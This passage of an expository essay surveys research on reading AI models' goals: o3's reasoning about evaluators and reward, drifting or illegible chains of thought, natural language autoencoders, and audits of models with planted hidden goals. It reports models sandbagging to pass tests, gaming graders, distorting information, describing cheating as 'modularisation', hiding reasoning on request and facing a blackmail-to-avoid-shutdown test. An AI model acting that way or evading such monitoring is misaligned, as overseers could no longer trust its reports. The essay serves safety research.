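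This minimal pair shows when the model thinks about evaluation, but not which outcome it wants. It might want to stay in use, please a grader, or do whatever it supposes its developers intend. A LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters* describes one chain of thought in which the model reasons that passing the test must require cunning, because an ordinary ChatGPT would answer well and fail. It therefore answers badly to prove that it is cunning. If this reasoning is taken literally, the model underperformed in order to pass. But when the researchers altered the setup to test whether this was the real cause, the results weren't clear. One of them wrote that the reasoning often fits "many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted. These stories should lead to different predictions in some cases, unlike Quine's rival translation manuals.

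Other evidence suggests that the model was aiming at reward. It searched its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, it increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward when these conflicted with direct instructions. It also often identified an alignment test correctly, reasoned at length, and then misbehaved anyway, which counts against the researchers' initial hypothesis that it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real.

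A model might still think about reward only as a means to something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by giving models contrasting beliefs. If one copy believes that graders reward caution and another believes that they reward speed, a model that wants reward should behave differently in the two cases, and a model that cares only about the task should not. With this approach, researchers don't first need to work out what the model means by "scoreboard".

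Researchers can also edit the reasoning and watch what the model does next. OpenAI reports that when it and Apollo removed passages in which a model reasoned about being evaluated, the model withheld or distorted information more often. When they inserted such passages, it did so less often. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on the thought of being tested, although an inserted sentence about a test may also act as a reminder to behave. Researchers could test single words the same way, by replacing "watchers" with "graders" in one copy of the reasoning and "customers" in another, then comparing the choices that follow. This would give a better idea of what "watchers" meant to the model than reading the reasoning alone.

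Safety training changed these habits unevenly. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent between the end of ability training and the released o3. In the scenario where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In the water plant scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in that last scenario had become honest or had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's turns.

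### Residue or change of meaning

Writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about whether the odd words mean anything. One of them, 1a3orn, lists six possible causes, which may operate together, and says what we would expect to see if each were true.

| Possible cause | What we should find |
|---|---|
| A language better suited to the problems | Deleting the odd words harms performance a lot |
| Residue that happened to accompany good reasoning | Deleting them does little or no harm |
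| Filler that breaks up a repetitive line of thought | They come in long runs, and deleting them does some harm |
| Concealment | They increase where people are likely to check |
| Aimless drift, like that of an isolated dialect | Penalising them costs nothing |
| Two learned habits that clash | They cluster on unusual questions |

Residue arises because training makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including any pointless repetition. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

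Asking a model what its unusual words mean has not helped much. One forum user gave o3 eight words it often used, beginning with "marinade parted illusions", and told it to think until it understood them. It counted letters, tried synonyms and shifted the alphabet, as if it were solving a cipher. Then it began producing similar strings and repeated one phrase 14 times, but never connected this behaviour with the puzzle. Another user replied that OpenAI's models handle a user's message and their own reasoning as separate channels, so a model might use a word in one that it can't explain in the other. Similarly, most English speakers use "the" correctly but would struggle to say what it means. The experiment is good evidence that o3 can't reliably explain its vocabulary, but weak evidence that the words have no function.

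The best-known deletion test comes from Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). According to the summary in Sullivan and Koller's *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), removing the illegible passages considerably harmed performance, which suggests that the passages were useful to the models. However, much of the gibberish Jose found in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, apparently came from a badly configured copy. Various firms run R1 for their customers, and when nostalgebraist repeated Jose's R1 experiment with a different firm in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the average illegibility score was 2.3 instead of 4.3. No answer scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported 29.4 per cent above 7. The clearer version also got fewer answers wrong, 29 per cent instead of 40.

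Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but thought the results on how models use illegible text might still be valid. Even if they are, a deletion test is hard to interpret. Cutting words leaves a text unlike anything the model would have written, and that alone could lower its score. A fair comparison would delete the same amount of ordinary text. A passage may also be useful without meaning anything, as muttering "think, think, think" before an exam question may help a student.

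Some apparent shorthand in models' reasoning comes from human writing. DeepSeek's V3.2 sometimes abbreviates "Dog" to "Dg" late in its reasoning. This makes the text longer for the model, which handles text in chunks called tokens, because "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two. The model also occasionally writes a wrong Chinese character with the same pronunciation as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by sound. It is probably imitating people's hurried notes.

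Transcripts of o3 from before its safety training suggest that the two sides were partly arguing about different things. The long repetitive strings are far rarer in these transcripts, so safety training seems to have caused most of them. Both sides now doubt that the strings serve any function. But o3 was already using "watchers" and "Redwood" in their new ways before safety training.

People still disagree about whether training for right answers changes the meanings of words by default. Sceptics note that other companies' models, some of them more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English. Their opponents answer that those companies may have trained the reasoning to be readable, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how each model was trained. For someone inferring goals, though, I think "watchers" is a greater hazard than "marinade", because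 readers may not notice that they have misunderstood it.

### What training permits and what it forces

Sullivan and Koller try to settle the question about defaults mathematically. They imagine the probability that a person would write each possible combination of reasoning and answer, and the probability that the model would. *Language drift* is the average, over what people write, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Suppose people write two pieces of reasoning equally often, while the model writes the first 99 per cent of the time and the second 1 per cent. The drift is then

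½ log₂(0.5/0.99) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.01) ≈ 2.3 bits

If the model never wrote the second piece at all, the drift would be infinite.

They prove three theorems about this quantity:

1. Training that rewards only right answers sets no upper limit on drift, because a model can earn full reward whatever it writes before the answer.
2. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked examples does set a finite limit.
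3. However much drift developers allow, allowing some larger amount makes a higher expected reward possible.

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers may have to choose between performance and reasoning that people can monitor. But the drift the theorem requires can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people get a question right 90 per cent of the time, whatever reasoning they write, and a model copies human reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Its drift is 0.53 bits. At 99.9999 per cent the drift is 1.5 bits, and if the model never erred it would be infinite. The proof likewise gives the best possible model infinite drift because people sometimes write wrong answers and that model never does.

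Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may be only in the answers, but argue that this would still be a change of language. They reason that if a model wrote what people usually write on a problem most of them get wrong, but got the answer right, its words must have changed their meaning. This argument overlooks a model that writes what the rare person who solves the problem would write. As that model improved, it would make people's common mistakes less and less often, so its drift would grow without limit while every line stayed as readable as a good textbook.

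The measure can also miss real gibberish. A model that wrote like a person half the time and produced nonsense the other half would make each human text half as probable as it should be, so its drift would be only 1 bit. The third theorem therefore shows that a model can't be perfect while making human mistakes, but not that its reasoning must become unreadable. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly lowered its performance, which is some practical evidence that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance.

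### Thirty small models

The experiments provide more evidence about legibility. Sullivan and Koller took three small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that had only been pretrained, and trained them on school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times by reward and five times by imitation, for a total of 30 runs. They then cut each chain of thought off at various points, hid the question, and had three other small models guess its final answer. They counted the reasoning as more legible when the answer was easier to guess.

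| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Right answers after imitation training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, other models reading | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, sister runs reading | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

A negative gap means readers followed the reward-trained runs less well than the imitation-trained ones. Qwen was the exception. It could already solve most of the problems it later got right, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Because Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, Sullivan and Koller infer that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, a reasonable hypothesis from three models and one set of problems.

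The bottom row tests for dialects by using other runs of the same model as readers. These runs were trained by the same method on the same problems and differed only in their random starting conditions. For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs were worse at reading one another than imitation-trained runs were, so each reward-trained run seems to have developed its own usage. If this holds for large models, an interpreter who had learned to read one run could not assume that another used words the same way. However, the imitation-trained runs had all copied the same human-written solutions, which would by itself give them a common style.

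Confusion is another possible explanation. In one example, a reward-trained Llama mixes up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but a model that gets three-quarters of its answers wrong may just have made a mistake. The gaps remained when they compared runs with similar accuracy, though, so confusion can't easily explain the whole effect.

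Reasoning can also be hard to follow because it leaves steps out. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, gave parts of them to weaker models, and checked whether the weaker models could finish the problems. Chains from more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. Its chains were short and seldom repeated themselves, so the missing steps may have helped weaker models more than definitions of unfamiliar terms would have.

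### GPT-6 Astra

Omission seems to have become the bigger problem in OpenAI's newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about its misbehaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they are shorter and leave out evidence a reader would need. Apollo found that Astra still reasoned about being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting, and therefore judged Astra's low rates of misbehaviour to be weak evidence about its alignment.

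Astra's reasoning can also mislead in ordinary words. When a coding task was impossible under the rules, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation, meaning the division of a program into tidy parts. Sol more openly described the same sort of workaround as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment. A word count would never flag "modularisation", so an interpreter would have to compare the reasoning with the code to notice that Astra was using the term to describe cheating.

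Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought when instructed. OpenAI gave its models problems along with rules about how to write the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. One test asked which official people called the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 wrote that this was a "weird constraint" and worked towards the answer anyway. Astra wrote a few lines about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly, so its reasoning used words with their ordinary meanings but didn't show how it reached the answer.

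## Translating internal states into sentences

While GPT-6 Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk, it must have been computing the answer somewhere in its activations. An interpreter who could read those activations would not have to rely on what the model writes. But someone has to put what the activations encode into words, and most tools for this need people to supply the concepts.

### Tools that need concepts from us

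The simplest kind of *probe* multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. To set the weights, researchers need activations they have labelled, for example as coming from honest or dishonest answers. They can therefore build a probe only for a concept that they have and can find examples of.

A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, each a fixed list of numbers, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not anyone can understand the directions. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the passages where a direction is strongest and names the direction after what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that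 a name can predict where a direction is active even if it describes only something that usually accompanies the real trigger. A concept that is rare in the training text may also get no direction of its own.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?" It needs no fixed list of concepts, but someone has to think of the question, and the question can suggest an answer. Field linguists avoid asking "Is this word plural?" for much the same reason. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by up to ten per cent either way. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained the model's answer with an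 irrelevant story about memorable brand names.

### A round trip through English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted descriptions of activations without having to supply the concepts or the questions. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* from the model under study, known as the target, and writes a description *z* of a few hundred words at most. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and turns it back into an activation, AR(*z*). Training tries to minimise

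L = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor returned 0.5 and 0.9, the error would be 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser's prompt asks it to describe a "concept" and contains a placeholder. The researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets more reward for those that lead to a smaller error. Meanwhile, training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error directly.

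The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, 1 − L/L₀, where L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the NLA explains 70 per cent of the variance.

This didn't work without preliminary training. The verbaliser had never been given an activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's answers from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from Claude's answers. After this *warm start*, the NLAs typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Training on the reconstruction error then raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent for three Claude models. A penalty for straying too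 far from the warm-start wording kept the descriptions readable.

Claude saw the snippets but not the activations, so the warm start depends on the quite charitable assumption that the target is thinking about whatever Claude would expect a reader of the text to be thinking about.

The method's best success came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. One user mentioned vodka and got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples. As with the best-confirmed decipherments, the reading led to independent evidence. Researchers using an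 oracle probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the model believed this user was secretly Russian.

### Codes, false claims and edits

The formula doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. The two models could develop a private code, which would mislead a reader who took the words at face value. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training.

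*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how rewording descriptions affected an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When a model outside the NLA reworded a description, the rebuilt activation typically moved 2.1 per cent as far as it would have if the description had been swapped for one of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent as far. However, one rewording in 20 moved it more than 25 per cent as far while apparently keeping the meaning, and reading the text didn't reveal which ones.

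The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the target was reading. An NLA's description of a passage about a royal dynasty might include a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a single true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

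The researchers trust a claim more when it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, and such claims were more likely to be true. But one verbaliser writes all these descriptions, so they aren't independent, just as the accounts of Chagnon's informants weren't. The researchers could also check only claims about the text, because rereading the passage can't show whether a claim about what the model is planning is false.

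Editing the descriptions is a better check on those claims. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one rebuilt activation from the other, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at that point. About half the time, Opus 4.6 then ended its line with the new rhyme, though some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

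Another edit bears more directly on goals. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description and added the resulting difference at a single point in the prompt, the model became much more likely to give an odd number. Since the edit mentions no new number, it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

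Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show that the internal state affects the choice. But they point out that the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. As in Chalmers's earthquake example, finding the proposition doesn't reveal the system's attitude to it.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

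Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. From each transcript they picked 50 random positions in the model's replies, and counted the transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 NLA descriptions mentioned an evaluation.

The rate was above 5 per cent on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 26 per cent for a widely used programming benchmark and 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1 per cent for conversations from ordinary use. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programmers counted as aware, and both were about designing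 evaluations.

These percentages depend on how many positions are counted, so they are not degrees of belief. If every position were independently and equally likely to produce a description mentioning a test, a rate of 26 per cent over 50 positions would require only about six such descriptions in 1,000, because 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 0.26. Counting 500 positions would raise the rate to about 95 per cent without any change in the model.

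The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model wrote down a suspicion in more transcripts than the measure counted as aware. Most of the random positions fell elsewhere in the long replies, but even the descriptions of words right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. On six evaluations, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the NLA measure rose or fell accordingly. On 11 evaluations, they rewrote the prompts to sound more like those of real users, and the measure fell or stayed the same.

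Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only the artificial style of a prompt would have changed in the same ways. A minimal pair could distinguish the two readings. A student who pastes an exam question into a chat produces an artificial-looking prompt without testing the model, while a well-disguised evaluation tests the model with a prompt that looks natural. If the descriptions mentioned a test for the student's prompt but not for the evaluation, "the model suspects a test" would be the wrong translation. OpenAI's researchers had reason to worry about the same thing with o3, whose choices didn't depend in any simple way on whether it was being evaluated or in real use.

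### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The reconstruction error can't show what the verbaliser's words mean. If the verbaliser swapped "mouse" and "rabbit", and the reconstructor made the same swap when reading them, the reconstructed activations and the error would stay the same. Quine's proxy functions similarly change what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. The warm start makes such a swap unlikely, and the paraphrase tests count against it, because replacing "rabbit" with "a small animal with long ears" would no longer produce the right activation.

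Paraphrasing is much less useful for catching a mistake about a whole thought. If the verbaliser writes "the model suspects a test" whenever the text merely looks like an exam, the reconstructor will learn to connect that thought with such text in any wording, and perhaps in French as well. No paraphrase would then reveal that the description is wrong about what the model suspects.

Šekrst and Geld give an example of a two-part description. The first part names the apologetic words that set off a state, and the second explains that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of what the state does, would lower the score little or not at all.

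Denamganaï tested how much a false claim in a description affects the reconstruction. He used the reconstructor to measure how well each description matched the real activation, since it should interpret the verbaliser's descriptions better than anything else could. The verbaliser's description of a conversation matched better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then wrote versions that changed a single claim, for instance making the user ask about copyright instead of trademarks. The original matched better than these versions only 60.2 per cent of the time, and the margin of error included the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A changed claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a description of the wrong conversation increased it by almost 24.

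The NLA was thus excellent at indicating *which* activation it was describing, but poor at distinguishing a true description from a nearly identical false one. Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which weakens the test. Because NLA descriptions often contain false claims, some of the originals were probably no more accurate than the altered versions, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent. All the changed claims were about the text and could be checked against it, so the test doesn't cover claims about what the model intends.

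The warm start also influences the verbaliser's later output. Claude's summaries were short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persisted through the later training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments that changed only the warm start of an NLA for Qwen. One version began with implausible descriptions. According to Denamganaï's account, it eventually explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for the normal version, but a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible. Even for the normal version, the share judged plausible was only 7.6 per cent, down from 21 per cent just after the warm start. Nobody checked how reliable the judging model was, and these NLAs were small and trained on relatively little data, so the exact figures may not carry over to Claude. The comparison still shows that reconstruction training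 does very little to correct a verbaliser that starts with implausible descriptions.

English vocabulary is a further limit. If the target uses a grouping that has no English name, the verbaliser can describe it at length, choose the nearest familiar word, or leave it out. The choice may barely change the reconstruction error. Even the best NLAs miss 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, and a small part of an activation can greatly affect what the system does. Every description of a robot's idea of "tidy" could simply say "tidy", because the useless arrangements that the idea includes fall in the missing part. Coining a word wouldn't help unless someone had already noticed that "tidy" was wrong.

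### More than the text already shows?

A description of a model's activations might be accurate and still add nothing to what anyone could learn about the model by reading its input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem in two earlier methods that use a language model to describe activations. They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained only by looking inside the model.

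The first test used questions that earlier studies had relied on to show that the methods worked, such as what currency a country uses. The better method, which read activations from Meta's Llama, answered 64 per cent correctly on average. Llama scored the same when it received only the text and the question, without activations. With another model, Ministral, answers based on the text alone were correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for answers based on activations. Success on these questions therefore isn't evidence that a method reads anything from inside the model.

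Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, which the verbaliser could not have learned about. Neither method got a single answer right. In another version, the target learned real foods and countries shuffled among the people, so that a person's name gave no clue. The verbaliser's answers fitted the stereotype suggested by the name better than they fitted what the target had learned. In a third version, the verbaliser had learned about the invented people but the target had not. The verbaliser still supplied their details in 12 to 50 per cent of its answers.

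These verbalisers were often reporting their own knowledge. They may also have failed on invented people because the details were hard to find in those activations by any method. In a related test, a simple probe for such details also did poorly, getting 18 to 38 per cent right.

An NLA's verbaliser begins as a copy of the target, so the two have nearly the same knowledge. This avoids the mismatch, but when a description mentions a fact, we can't easily tell whether it came from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

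Newer tests are more encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English, wording each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen did better reading an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger model could have got at least some of this information without using Qwen's activations.

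An interpreter also has to rule out findings that would turn up in any network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on activations have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

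In one experiment, a probe learned to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, using the internal states of a randomised copy of BERT, an older language model. A random network has learned nothing about films, but it scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so a probe can still detect a word like "awful".

Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If *k* of *B* copies do at least as well as the real network, the estimated chance of a random network doing so is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1). Every layer of the real BERT beat guessing on the film reviews, but none clearly beat the 20 random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers clearly beat the copies. The test is demanding with so few copies, because the real network must beat all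 20 to fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Doing so gives an estimate of 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and a single random copy that does as well raises it to 9.5 per cent.

NLAs need a similar control. A verbaliser could probably learn to summarise the text from a random network's activations, and the warm start would teach it to present the summary as what the model is "thinking about". An NLA's claims would be evidence of thought only if such a verbaliser didn't also make them.

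### Searching for a planted goal

When there is no known answer to check against, researchers can create one by training a model to have a goal they chose. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal this way and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

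The goal was to do whatever *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training, would rate highly. The trainers wrote documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 supposed preferences of all reward models, such as for chocolate in recipes and against sending people to doctors. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why.

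Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied its tools. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just list the target's odd habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, according to Anthropic's announcement. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

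A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits, because its training text didn't contain that idea. The NLA's training text didn't contain the Oxford documents either, but its verbaliser was a copy of the target model, which had been trained on them.

The verbaliser might have decoded the idea from the activation, or the activation might only have triggered something it had learned from the Oxford documents. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the target was acting on the idea when it added the chocolate, but not to one who wants to know only what the target has learned. Running the same verbaliser on activations from a version of the target without the planted goal would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the output still mentioned reward models, it would be coming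 from what the verbaliser had learned from the documents.

The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found the idea. NLAs trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual preferences but not of reward models. At a win rate of 15 per cent, most audits still fail. Ten independent attempts would include at least one win about 80 per cent of the time, but in a real audit there would be no known answer to check the ten reports against, so someone would have to work out which of them was right.

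Simple search can do better when the evidence is available. An auditor who could search the documents the target had first learned from often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and adding the NLA did not help. Denamganaï also cites AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, on which well-designed questioning beat tools that examine a model's internals, including activation oracles.

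### Newer versions

In later work in 2026, Bazzani and Mossing improved NLAs by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions in the text. They then added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which also reduces the risk of making false claims.

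They also found that more training isn't always better. Every test score rose sharply over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving but some scores fell, including the one for whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a mathematics problem. Evidently, the information that helps rebuild an activation isn't always what an auditor needs.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, put the difference between two models' activations into words. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases. Auditors could use this method to investigate what a stage of training changed, provided they had kept a copy of the model from before that stage. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead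 scores how well candidate phrases match an activation. It tests whether the answer depends on the activation by swapping in another one, keeping the candidates the same, and checking whether the ranking changes. However, the right phrase still has to be among the candidates.

Bazzani and Mossing cite experiments by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on whether interpretability tools help predict if a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript. This result bears most directly on goals, because a correct description of a system's goal should help with this kind of prediction. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

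### Goals that have no English name

In all these tests, people planted the right answer, so it had to be something they could put into words. The Oxford study was in English, and the target learned its goal partly by reading sentences about it, so the verbaliser, a copy of the target, already had suitable words. The secret words were single English nouns and verbs, such as "moon" and "jump". These tests measure how well a tool finds a familiar concept that a model is hiding. They don't measure how often it would find a goal that only partly overlaps one of our concepts, or matches none of them.

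Researchers could make the test harder by using a goal they don't know how to name. They could take an unlabelled direction from another network, reward a model for producing text that scores highly on it, and keep the scoring program to check the auditor's answer. An auditor might report that the model prefers "clear writing". The researchers would then pick pairs of new passages in which the clearer one scores lower, and ask the auditor to predict which passage in each pair the model would choose. If the predictions failed, "clear writing" would be a mistranslation, even if it had fitted every passage the auditor had read.
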